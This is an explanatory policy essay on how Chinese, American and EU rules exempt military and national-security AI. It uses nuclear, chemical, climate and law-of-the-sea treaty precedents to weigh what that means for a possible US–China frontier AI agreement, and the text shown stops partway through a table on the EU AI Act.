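# National-security exemptions in US and European AI rules, and what they mean for limits on any state's military AI

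## China's military carve-out and the kinds of national-security exemption

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence tend to exempt military and intelligence activity from the general rules. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national-security purposes. The United States has separate rules for AI in its "national security systems", the government computer systems that support intelligence, command and weapons. In China, the body that commands the armed forces writes the rules for military data and networks. A national-security exemption is any rule that takes military, defence or intelligence activity out of a law, or lets a government take it out.

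Some people want the United States and China to agree on limits to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. These exemptions raise the question of whether such a restraint commitment from Beijing would cover the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and the security services.

Whether a Chinese promise on AI would cover the military depends on who in Beijing makes it and how they carry it out. A treaty in the name of the People's Republic would bind the whole state, including the People's Liberation Army, because international law does not let a government use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. But if Beijing relied only on the ministries that regulate its AI companies to carry out the promise, it would probably not be applied to the military.

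### Who can give the PLA an order

The PLA is the army of the Chinese Communist Party and takes its orders from the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The Party and the state formally have separate commissions, but the same people sit on both. The Commission does not answer to the State Council, China's cabinet, which oversees the ministries that deal with AI companies. A Chinese ministry cannot give orders to a body outside its own line of authority, and the industry ministry and an army unit have no common superior below the Party's top leadership. So a ministry official who learned that a PLA laboratory was training a dangerous model could not fine the laboratory, inspect it or order it to stop, and could at most refer the matter to superiors.

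The Commission also writes the military's own regulations. Military writers discuss rules for AI in public, but the purpose of those rules is not necessarily restraint. *军规先于算法* ("Military rules come before algorithms", 2026), an article in the PLA's newspaper 解放军报, opens with combat power. It argues that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war through organisation, tactics and command as well as technology.

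### What Chinese scholars have drafted

China has no general AI law yet, so the clearest picture of how one might treat the military comes from academics. In March 2024, six professors and an engineer from a government research institute circulated a complete 96-article draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Under Article 95, military development and use of AI "shall be separately regulated by the Central Military Commission".

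The position of that sentence matters a little. Article 95 first lists what the law would not apply to at all: personal and family use, scientific research, and free and open-source AI. The military sentence follows separately. The drafters gave the job of making rules for military AI to another body rather than exempting it from all rules.

Article 77 is the clearest example of what the PLA would escape, and the clause closest to what a restraint commitment would need. It would require developers of general-purpose AI to make their systems safe through "value alignment and other technical means", assess them regularly and report the results to the civilian AI regulator. A PLA laboratory would be exempt from these duties. Some civilian laboratories might also avoid them, since a company could try to pass off a large training run as scientific research.

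A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, had used different wording the year before in *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project that hosts translations of Chinese technology policy. This model law puts a new National AI Office in charge. Under Article 12, other government departments and "military-related departments" are to cooperate closely and coordinate, each within its own responsibilities. This could be read as friendlier to a restraint commitment than the 2024 draft, because it gives the military a part in the common system. But the article gives the Office no power to command the military departments, and it would be hard to prove that they had breached a duty to coordinate.

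Both texts are scholars' proposals, and no legislature has adopted either. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the 2024 text as proposed and not enacted. Zhejiang University released a more recent proposal, the second version of its own expert draft, on 7 November 2026. The journalist 杨 (2026), in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版*, introduced that draft through everyday problems with AI agents, such as who bears the loss when an agent orders the wrong takeaway meal.

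### What the enacted rules provide

The 2024 drafters did not invent their military sentence. China's legislature had already used the same device twice.

The older case is the Cybersecurity Law, which the legislature passed in 2016 and amended in October 2025. *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), translates the current text. The amendments, in force since January 2026, added a clause on AI, Article 20, which commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and security supervision. The supervisors in Article 9 are civilian agencies, including the cyberspace authorities, the telecommunications ministry and the police, while under Article 79 the Commission "shall separately regulate the security protection of military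 networks".

The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, has a similar clause in Article 54, but the English translations differ. In DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, the Commission makes the measures for military data "according to provisions separate from this Law", which suggests that the Law does not govern them. The Chinese original, printed below DigiChina's translation, has 依据本法另行制定, which means that the Commission makes the measures separately but *in accordance with* this Law. The English version on the Cyber Policy Portal, a database of national cyber policies, gets this right.

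So the statute does require the Commission to follow the law's principles when it writes military data rules. The constraint is weak, because Article 54 names no outside body that could tell the Commission it had strayed. Still, anyone who cites this law as proof that Chinese statutes do not apply to the military has probably relied on a wrong translation.

Both clauses cover military networks or military data, not everyone who works for the military. As worded, they would leave a company that trained a model for the PLA on its own commercial computing cluster as an ordinary "network operator" with ordinary duties to civilian regulators. But under Article 78 of the Cybersecurity Law and Article 53 of the Data Security Law, the rules on state secrets also apply to any network or data set that involves such secrets. A Chinese regulator might therefore have authority over the contractor and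 still learn little about the contract, and a foreign inspector would learn less.

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, exclude the military without mentioning it. Article 2 limits them to services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. This leaves out internal PLA models, but also internal models at commercial laboratories, so the measures miss a good deal of civilian frontier development. Enforcement has also focused on public services. *China's AI Law* (2025), from Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported the first publicly disclosed penalties against Chinese AI firms under these and related rules. Shanghai regulators had caught three companies putting services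 back online without approval or adequate safeguards. Typical violations included a website that cloned a user's voice without consent.

Ten government departments issued the newest rules, on ethics review of AI research, in April 2026. The rules contain no military clause. According to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), they cover any AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks, for example to life and health or to public order. An annex requires a second, expert review for highly autonomous decision-making systems in settings with safety risks, a category that would include plenty of military software. Read literally, the rules might seem to cover PLA laboratories.

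The enforcement provisions make that reading hard to defend. Article 9 puts the duties on universities, research institutes, hospitals, companies and "other entities". The supervisors are the science and industry ministries, other State Council departments and provincial authorities, none of which commands soldiers. Article 32 provides for violators to be punished under other statutes, including the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law, which leave military networks and military data to the Commission.

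One counterexample is the set of general measures on ethics review that ten bodies issued in 2023 for all of science, including AI. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) lists the Science and Technology Committee of the Central Military Commission among the ten. The text defines the supervising departments as State Council ministries and provincial authorities, so it does not settle who would review a PLA project. But the joint signature is a precedent for a single rule signed by both the civilian government and the Commission, which a restraint commitment would need.

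### The security services

None of the military clauses above covers the security services. The Ministry of State Security, which runs intelligence and counter-intelligence, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, both belong to the State Council. Under Article 84 of the 2024 scholars' draft, any state organ that develops or uses AI would have to comply with the law, and either its superior or the AI regulator could order it to correct a violation.

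In practice, these ministries help run the system that would regulate them. The police help enforce the Cybersecurity Law, and Article 30 requires network operators to give technical support to both the police and the state-security agencies. In September 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks to be created quickly, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). A civilian AI regulator might have a formal standing toward Chen's ministry that it lacks toward the PLA, but it is hard to imagine the regulator using it.

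### Where the AI law stands

A national AI law could change some of this. The State Council listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but replaced it in 2025 with a vaguer aim to advance legislation for AI's "sound development". Zhang Linghan, who led the 2024 scholars' draft, argued in the *Legal Daily* that the new wording did not make a law less urgent. The Geopolitechs newsletter agreed that China was not giving up on regulation, but doubted that the legislature would adopt anything like the EU's AI Act.

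In July 2026 a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency, promised to speed up work on the AI Law, according to 钛媒体's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*, a brief from the Chinese technology site TMTPost. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the same agency, went further, promising faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation, more laws on data, computing power and algorithms, and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a report by the business outlet Caixin. Wang gave no date in the remarks that Caixin reported, and China still had no unified AI statute.

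The planning agency is a State Council body and cannot legislate for the PLA. Given Article 79, Article 54 and the scholars' Article 95, any AI law will probably have a sentence near the end that leaves the regulation of military AI to the Central Military Commission.

### Four forms of exemption

Exemptions differ in ways that matter to anyone trying to negotiate around them. Four forms recur in Chinese, American, European and international rules.

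| Form | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope exclusion | The law never applies to the activity | Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, on purely military, defence and national-security systems |
| Separate track | A parallel set of rules, often partly secret, governs what the general rules leave out | The Central Military Commission's rules for military networks, under Article 79 of China's Cybersecurity Law |
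| Waiver | A named body gets permission to depart from a rule that otherwise applies to it | The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, under which the deputy secretary of defense could waive a senior review in cases of urgent military need |
| Self-judging exception | The state that invokes the exception decides whether its conditions hold, and no court or inspector does | The security exception in the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, as the United States reads it: a state may take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security |

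The Chinese military clauses create separate tracks, as do the American rules for national security systems. The 2023 generative AI measures instead use a scope exclusion. A separate track gives a negotiator a counterpart, because some office writes the military's rules and could add a treaty limit to them if its leaders wished. A scope exclusion doesn't point to any such office, though the state may have military rules elsewhere. A waiver is needed only where the rule applies, and it may leave a record that an inspector could ask to see.

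The self-judging exception is the most awkward for a treaty, because a state can use it to do what the treaty forbids and then deny any breach. Governments also disagree about which exceptions are self-judging. In 2019, a World Trade Organization panel rejected the US view that the trade exception is self-judging and held that it could review whether the exception's conditions were met.

### The reciprocity argument

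If asked to bind the PLA, Beijing is likely to ask which civilian regulator can enter an American intelligence agency's data centre and stop a training run, or which European regulator can inspect a French or German military model under the AI Act. The reciprocity argument is that a state cannot credibly ask for limits on another state's military AI while it exempts its own.

The incentives are a more serious problem than the charge of hypocrisy, which is not very strong because states make hypocritical demands all the time and sometimes get what they want. Civilian and military programs can use the same chips and much the same models. A civil-only agreement, one that covers companies and civilian agencies but not military or intelligence programs, therefore lets each government move the work it has promised to stop into an exempt program. Each has to assume that the other could do this,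 so the prudent response is to keep its own exempt program running as insurance. The other side will see signs of it and do the same. Asking the rival to open its military sites first does not help, because whoever opens first gives up secrets and gets nothing back. If this is right, a government that wants limits on the PLA has to begin by offering to limit its own military.

The argument infers what a state would accept in a treaty from what it leaves out of its domestic law, and that inference may be wrong. A parliament might exclude the army from a product-safety law for jurisdictional reasons, while the same country's diplomats are willing to accept inspectors at military sites if the other side does too. Does exempting one's own military at home already undermine the case for binding someone else's, or is the case undermined only when a state refuses to be bound by the agreement it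 is proposing?

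## 1968 to 2009: how earlier treaties dealt with military and secret sites

American diplomats encountered the reciprocity argument in 1967, while trying to finish the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The draft would have required countries without nuclear weapons to open their nuclear plants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but it placed no similar requirement on countries that had them. West Germany, Japan and other industrial states objected, partly because they feared that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not their American competitors.

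On 2 December President Lyndon Johnson promised that the United States would not ask any country to accept safeguards that it was unwilling to accept itself. Once the treaty's safeguards applied, the IAEA could inspect all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer. These offers answered the commercial complaint but did not change the military imbalance. The main objectors eventually joined the treaty anyway.

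### Nuclear safeguards

The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, has two classes of member. Nuclear-weapon states are those that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* lists them as China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All other members must renounce nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection, on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The five nuclear-weapon states may keep their weapons, subject to a vague duty to negotiate disarmament, and the treaty does not require them to accept IAEA inspections.

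Any inspection the five nuclear-weapon states accept is therefore voluntary. The American offer took effect thirteen years after it was made. According to the State Department's analysis, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, the agreement dates from November 1977 and entered into force in December 1980. The agreement covers civil facilities, except those of direct national security significance, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Additional Protocol Bulletin* (2008) adds that the United States decides which facilities are eligible.

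After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered how much of Iraq's nuclear weapons program the existing safeguards had missed. The IAEA responded with a model Additional Protocol, which gives it more information and access to more places. The United States adopted the model's full text but added an exclusion, in Article 1.b, for activities with direct national security significance and their associated locations and information. Congress stated in the U.S. Code that joining was "completely voluntary" and was meant to show commitment to the system. The American protocol entered into force in January 2009.

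The implementing law is stricter than the protocol. Article 1.b lets the government keep inspectors out, but the U.S. Code's *Protection of National Security Information and Activities* prohibits declarations and inspections under the protocol for any "current or former" Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance. A president who wanted to show the IAEA such a site would have to find another legal route.

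The other nuclear powers also wrote terms to suit themselves. All five NPT nuclear-weapon states, and India, have protocols that differ significantly from the model, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's fact sheet *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021). China's mainly covers its nuclear dealings with non-nuclear-weapon states, so it opens much less to inspectors than the American one does. This pattern is only weak evidence that the others copied the United States, because the NPT gave each of the five the same right to refuse, and they would probably have used it whatever the United States did.

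Countries without nuclear weapons also have a military exemption, though a narrower one. The NPT prohibits nuclear explosives but not every military use of nuclear energy, and some states wanted to keep the option of nuclear-powered ships. Under paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, a state may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a permitted military use such as submarine fuel. It must first tell the IAEA, confirm that it has not committed the material to peaceful use only, and promise not to make explosives from it. The state and the IAEA then agree on how long to suspend safeguards, and the state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The IAEA cannot approve or reject the military activity and has no right to classified information about it.

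This provision went almost unused for half a century. Canada planned nuclear submarines in 1987 but gave them up two years later. In 2018 Iran told the IAEA that it intended to develop naval nuclear propulsion, and in 2021 Australia announced that it would acquire nuclear submarines with American and British help. Brazil, which has been developing a nuclear submarine for decades, has also opened talks with the IAEA. China has objected strongly to the Australian plan as a dangerous precedent. The worry is reasonable, because less trusted governments will ask for whatever terms Australia gets. But Iran's announcement came first, so it can't have been copying Australia.

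The NPT has worked better than one might expect from its unequal terms. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Of those nine, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Much of the treaty's success is probably due to security guarantees from the superpowers. Many non-nuclear states still resent its terms.

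The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor model for an agreement between the United States and China, because neither would accept the position of the countries that gave up nuclear weapons. When the nuclear powers wanted limits on each other, they negotiated treaties that bound their own armed forces. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union and the United States inspected each other's missile bases.

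### Chemical weapons and managed access

Every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 undertakes never, under any circumstances, to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. The ban mainly binds armies, and it exempts no group of countries. President George H. W. Bush announced in May 1991 that the United States would accept a complete ban even if some other nations kept their weapons, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a brief against ratification from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Another Heritage paper urged the Senate to demand a new treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would let certain countries keep chemical weapons. The Senate approved the Convention in April 1997 without that change.

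The negotiators' harder problem was inspection. In 1984 the United States had proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", which seemed a safe demand while the Soviet Union was sure to refuse. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted mandatory challenge inspections, and American defence and intelligence officials had to think about foreign inspectors at their own secret sites. By 1991 the United States was arguing for weaker inspections. Meanwhile, British officials had been staging practice inspections at their own military facilities to see how much they could hide without making the visit pointless. The American concerns and the British trials led to the system called managed access.

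Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member may request a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory, public or private, military or civilian. The request goes to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours. The host must let inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. It can remove sensitive papers, shroud equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to a test for the presence or absence of relevant substances. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings and see only those. If the host gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern by other means, and it may not use these protections to conceal a violation.

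Managed access is meant to let a government protect legitimate secrets without refusing inspectors altogether, but Congress also wanted a right to refuse. Section 307 of the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, now in the U.S. Code, lets the president deny a request to inspect any American facility on determining that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The Act also bars the transfer of samples to foreign laboratories. If the owner does not consent to a challenge inspection, the U.S. Code requires the government to obtain a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.

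The warrant rule is easy to defend, since the Convention lets a host state take account of its constitutional limits on searches. Section 307 is much harder to reconcile with the Convention, which gives states no general right to refuse inspections on security grounds and forbids reservations to its articles. A president who used the clause to refuse a valid request would be acting lawfully under US law but would almost certainly put the United States in breach of the Convention.

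While Congress was still debating such exemptions, the chemical-weapons specialist Amy Smithson warned in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Issues in Science and Technology) that other countries would "surely exploit these loopholes" by refusing American challenge inspections or blocking the analysis of samples abroad. Her prediction about refusals remains untested. Nearly 25 years after the Convention took effect, the Arms Control Association (2021) was still urging members to "establish a precedent for challenge inspections", so no government has cited section 307 to turn inspectors away. It is less clear whether any other legislature borrowed the section's wording.

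It is odd that no state has requested a challenge inspection, given provocations such as the April 2018 chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma, which killed about 43 people. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) examined what a formal request would involve and described it as "uncharted territory". Governments may fear that a request would expose their intelligence sources, or that an inspection would find nothing and so clear a guilty state. The American clause might also have discouraged Washington from demanding inspections abroad that it could refuse at home, but there is no direct evidence of that.

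Verification under the Convention has relied mostly on routine inspections. The Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* describes the treaty as unique in the "depth and breadth" of its verification compared with the NPT and the ban on biological weapons. In its first seventeen years the OPCW carried out more than 5,000 inspections in 86 countries, many of them at military storage and destruction sites. The two largest possessors, the United States and Russia, both missed the treaty's deadlines for destroying their stocks (Koplow 2013), but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. In the serious violations, such as Syria's attacks and the nerve-agent poisonings that Western governments blame on Russia, states broke the rule and denied it, and did not rely on any exemption.

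The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 binds militaries but gives nobody access to check that they comply. The Soviet Union joined as one of its three depositaries and then ran an enormous secret biological weapons program, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol, arguing in part that it would put national security and business secrets at risk, and the Convention still has no inspectors.

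### Military fuel in the climate treaties

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrial countries, and the Pentagon feared that limits on fuel would restrict its operations. Declassified American records document the negotiation almost day by day.

On 31 October 1997, American diplomats gave the Russian delegation the U.S. State Department's *Statement of the United States of America* (1997), which asked for support for "some kind of national security or national emergency provision" because emission limits might delay decisions about training and sending multilateral peacekeeping forces. According to a memo from that November, *Climate Treaty* (1997), the Defense Department had sought a blanket exemption for all military operations and training, but no other agency or White House office supported it. The State Department resisted raising the subject at Kyoto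 at all. Its staff advised that if the delegation had to raise it, it should ask for a decision of the conference or a statement by the chair rather than a clause in the protocol, because either would attract less attention and could wait until late in the meeting.

The delegation did roughly this. On 3 December, the U.S. State Department's *Third Conference of the Parties to the Climate Convention* (1997), a report from Kyoto, called the military exemption "very problematic" and mentioned draft language treating it as a question of methodology. Eight days later the conference adopted a decision titled *Methodological issues related to the Kyoto protocol* (UNFCCC, 1997). Paragraph 4 restated an accounting rule that countries report fuel sold for international shipping and aviation (bunker fuel) separately from their national totals. Paragraph 5 applied the same treatment to emissions from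 "multilateral operations pursuant to the Charter of the United Nations". At least one of the countries involved still had to include other emissions from operations in its total. Wickwire's *Climate Change* (1997), a State Department cable to all diplomatic posts, reported that the Pentagon had achieved its three objectives and called the outcome "a major victory". The third was to let countries decide among themselves how to account for emissions from multilateral operations.

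Kyoto exempted less of the military's emissions than people often say. Burkely Hermann of the National Security Archive, quoted in *National security and climate change* (2022), concluded from the documents that the exemptions were narrower than either the Pentagon or the treaty's critics would have liked. A government paper, *Climate Treaty and National Security* (1998), supports his conclusion, because it shows that emissions from military operations and training inside the United States would have counted towards the national total, as would those from military buildings and ordinary vehicles.

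However, the exemption's limits were unclear. In a March 1998 memo to President Clinton, *Climate Change/Military*, four White House advisers (Steinberg, Stern and colleagues, 1998) gave the 1991 Gulf War, Bosnia and Grenada as examples of operations it covered. The UN General Assembly had condemned the 1983 invasion of Grenada as a flagrant violation of international law. If Grenada could count as an operation under the UN Charter, almost any intervention with allies probably could too, and the decision did not say who would judge whether an operation qualified.

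By the same memo's figures, the Defense Department produced only 1.4 percent of American carbon emissions, and its operations and training produced 0.8 percent. The advisers nevertheless recommended that the administration publicly oppose any domestic emission limits on operations and training, largely to blunt Republican attacks on the treaty. The administration had adopted this policy by November, but the United States never ratified the treaty. Other countries could still use the exemption the Pentagon had sought, and they didn't have to copy it or even invoke it.

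The Paris Agreement of 2015 ended the automatic exemption but imposed no military obligations. The New Republic reported at the time that countries would not have to cut military emissions and that each government could choose which sectors to cut. Eleven years later, most governments say nothing about cutting military emissions. *Militaries and conflict* (2026), by the Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), a British charity that campaigns for better reporting, examined the national climate plans that governments file under the agreement. It found no relevant mention of militaries in the American, Chinese or Russian plans, and no explicit promise by any government to cut military emissions. It cites an estimate that the everyday activity of armed forces causes about 5.5 percent of global emissions, compared with about 3 percent for shipping.

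A national climate target can cover an army's fuel without mentioning the army, but outsiders can't check whether it does. A country table in CEOBS's *A framework for military greenhouse gas emissions reporting* rates Turkey, Iran and Poland "very poor" because they report no military data. CEOBS's *COP31* (2026) noted that the November 2026 climate summit in Turkey had no thematic day on peace, although two earlier summits had held one. This should discourage anyone who hopes to bring militaries into an AI agreement by deleting a military exemption, because governments that did not want to report on their armed forces avoided doing so without needing an exemption.

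### Military activities at sea

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea normally requires its members to accept binding settlement of their disputes, by an international court or by arbitration. Article 298(1)(b) lets a state declare that it does not accept this for disputes about military activities. The clause was part of a compromise between governments that wanted compulsory jurisdiction and those that wanted it to be optional, and some would not have ratified the Convention without it. The Convention's rules still apply to a navy whose government makes the declaration, except those on protecting the marine environment, from which Article 236 exempts warships.

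Many states have taken up the option. UNCLOS Debate's *Other parties will respect U.S. declaration on "military activities"*, a page on a website about American ratification, lists eleven, including China, Russia, France, the United Kingdom and Ukraine. The exclusion also limits the state that makes it, because under Article 298(3) that state can't bring a military dispute against another member without that member's consent.

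Tribunals have kept the exception for military activities within limits. China invoked it in a 2006 declaration, so when the Philippines brought an arbitration over the South China Sea, the judges had to decide whether China's construction of artificial islands was military. China had repeatedly said in public that the purpose was civilian. In 2016 the tribunal accepted this and ruled against the construction, but declined to judge a standoff between Chinese ships and Philippine marines at Second Thomas Shoal, which it considered plainly military. In 2019 Russia relied on its own declaration after seizing three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea thought the seizure looked more like law enforcement and ordered Russia to release the ships and their crews.

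The United States has never joined UNCLOS, but its proposed declaration, reproduced in UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. has resolved the ambiguity in military activities exemption clause*, would give each state "the exclusive right to determine" whether its activities are military, with no review. The treaty's optional exception for military activities would then be self-judging, and China could use that reading as easily as the United States. The tribunal in the South China Sea case could reject the military label because it had the power to review whether the label was accurate.

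In trade law, a rival has already borrowed an American argument. Ukraine complained to the World Trade Organization that Russia had restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods. Russia argued, as Washington long had, that the security exception was self-judging, and the United States told the panel that it agreed with Russia on this point. In 2019 the panel rejected that reading and reviewed the measures, but found that Russia had met the exception's conditions.

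The Law of the Sea Convention works well enough, with around 170 members and a steady flow of cases, but its military exception has left some old disputes unresolved. *Military Activities* (2025), a chapter in a book on the law of the sea, describes a continuing disagreement over what navies may do in another country's exclusive economic zone, the waters that extend up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. Some maritime powers think they may operate there much as they do on the high seas. A court could have settled this by now if the states that disagree most had agreed to let one hear it.

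### Refusing inspectors and refusing the rule

Treaties that bind armed forces are not unusual. Examples include the bans on chemical and biological weapons and the 1987 missile treaty. Most military exemptions come from treaties on subjects such as energy, climate, trade or the sea, where the military is one user among many. An AI agreement could follow either pattern. Negotiators who start from rules for companies will tend to keep the exemptions in those rules, but starting from a dangerous capability would naturally lead them to consider everyone who has it, including the military.

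The NPT permits American nuclear warheads, while section 307 of the 1998 American chemical weapons law lets the president refuse inspections. Because the warheads are legal under the NPT, no inspection, leak or satellite photograph could show that possessing them is a breach. A nerve-gas stockpile at an American base would be illegal even if the president had kept inspectors away. A whistleblower or another government could still produce evidence of it, and the refusal would itself be suspicious. When a state accepts a rule but resists inspection, its rivals can still expose a breach if they learn enough by other means. In the case of the Soviet biological weapons program, they learned too little for nearly twenty years.

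## 2021 to 2026: how the EU AI Act came to exclude national security

The EU's AI Act began as a product-safety law. The scope article in the European Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 exempted AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". The exemption did not mention national security, so on its face an intelligence service that bought an AI system would have had to follow the same law as a police force or a bank. The Act that entered into force on 1 August 2024 excludes military, defence and national-security uses, even when a private company carries them out.

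National governments made that change, and they had agreed most of the wording by November 2022.

### From one sentence to three

The Commission proposes EU laws. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the elected Parliament each adopt a position and then negotiate a common text. Slovenia chaired the Council's work in the second half of 2021, and its draft of 29 November, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2021), added "or national security" to the military exclusion. Slovenia presented this as a clarification and relied on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state.

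Slovenia also rewrote the matching recital. Recitals are numbered explanations at the front of an EU law that guide its interpretation but create no duties. The Commission had wanted to exclude military systems only where their use fell under the EU's common foreign and security policy. Slovenia deleted that condition and argued that public international law was a better framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

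Civil society groups objected while the Council was still drafting. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, which seven other organisations endorsed, argued that nobody can define in advance a technology that serves only national security. Its example was the Pegasus phone spyware, nominally a national security tool, which governments allegedly also used and abused in ordinary law enforcement. It proposed a narrower military exclusion and no blanket exclusion for national security. Governments would have had to show in each case that an exemption was strictly necessary and proportionate.

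On 18 November 2022, the member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). The text widened the exclusion by adding "defence" and extending it to private bodies. Its recital on the exclusion is almost word for word the same as Recital 24 of the final Act.

Leaked minutes show that France cared most about excluding security and defence. Its representative told the other ambassadors that day that the exclusion "must be maintained at all costs", according to *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025). Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria backed France at a later meeting. By then the exclusion was already in the Council's draft, and France was defending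 it ahead of the talks with Parliament. The unanimous vote suggests that no government was prepared to fight the exclusion, though some may not have minded it.

The official reasons were the limits of EU competence and the operational needs of security agencies. Critics suspect that governments mainly wanted freedom to watch people. The French record offers some evidence for this, including a demand, in a letter of November 2023, that police be able to search for people involved in violent extremism by a visible sign of their religious or political belief. But that letter was about limits on the police, whom the Act does cover. The police also lobbied for their own exceptions. Statewatch's *Automating Authority* quotes an internal document in which an informal group of senior officers took credit for "important changes in the Council position". Press coverage often confuses the police exceptions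 with the national-security exclusion, which makes the exclusion look wider than it is.

Parliament's position of June 2023 kept the Commission's military-only wording. The final talks began on 6 December 2023 and lasted a day and a half. Negotiators reached the Act's list of banned practices only at six in the morning, after talking through the night. A parliamentary source told Maggiore and colleagues that the fight over national security was "one of the toughest and we lost it". Parliament did not lose everything, because the final article contains the word "exclusively", which was in the Commission's proposal but is missing from the recital that the Council approved in 2022.

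### What the final words cover

Article 2(3), reprinted with its recitals in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, now has three paragraphs. The first keeps the Act out of areas beyond EU law and protects member states' powers over national security "in any event". The second contains the main exclusion, which exempts AI systems "where and in so far" as they are sold, supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The third exempts systems that have not been supplied in the EU but whose output is used there exclusively for those purposes. A European defence ministry can therefore buy analysis from an AI system running in Virginia without bringing the American operator under the Act.

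The word "exclusively" makes the exclusion depend on purpose. If a supplier offers a system for both an excluded purpose and a civilian or police one, the Act covers the system and the supplier must make it comply. But an army that buys an ordinary commercial system and uses it for defence is outside the Act for that use, whether or not it modifies the system first.

The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it also covers contractors. For example, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) treat a private operator's use of live face recognition for an intelligence agency as outside the Act. The wording also means that an army using AI to allocate places in its nurseries is not exempt just because it is an army.

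Recital 24 cites Article 4(2) to justify excluding both defence and national security, but it gives a different additional reason for each. It says the defence policies of the member states and the EU are subject to public international law, which it calls "the more appropriate legal framework" for regulating AI used in lethal force and other military activities. For national security, it cites the "specific nature and operational needs" of the work and the national rules that already govern it.

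The reason given for excluding defence is weak for frontier models. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, Constantino and van der Linden (2025) list the treaties that would apply to military AI, from the Hague Regulations of 1907 to the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their protocols. Those treaties govern how armies fight and treat people in war. They do not limit how capable a model a defence ministry may train, or require the kind of safety test that the AI Act requires of companies. Constantino and van der Linden also doubt that the treaties deter much in wartime, because enforcement comes years later, if at all.

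Article 4(2) protects the powers of member states, so it does not cover the EU's own bodies. Under the Commission's guidelines, the Act applies to Europol, the EU police agency, and Frontex, its border agency, but Statewatch found that the EU's large policing and migration databases are exempt until 2030.

### One system and several buyers

Suppose a company sells software that picks faces out of live video. Its customers are an intelligence service, a police force, a shopping centre, and householders who want it for their front doors. The Act classes remote face recognition as high-risk, the category with the heaviest duties short of a ban.

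| Buyer | The company's duties under the Act | The buyer's duties under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence service | None for a version made only for this purpose; the full set if it sells the general product | None, even for live identification in the street |
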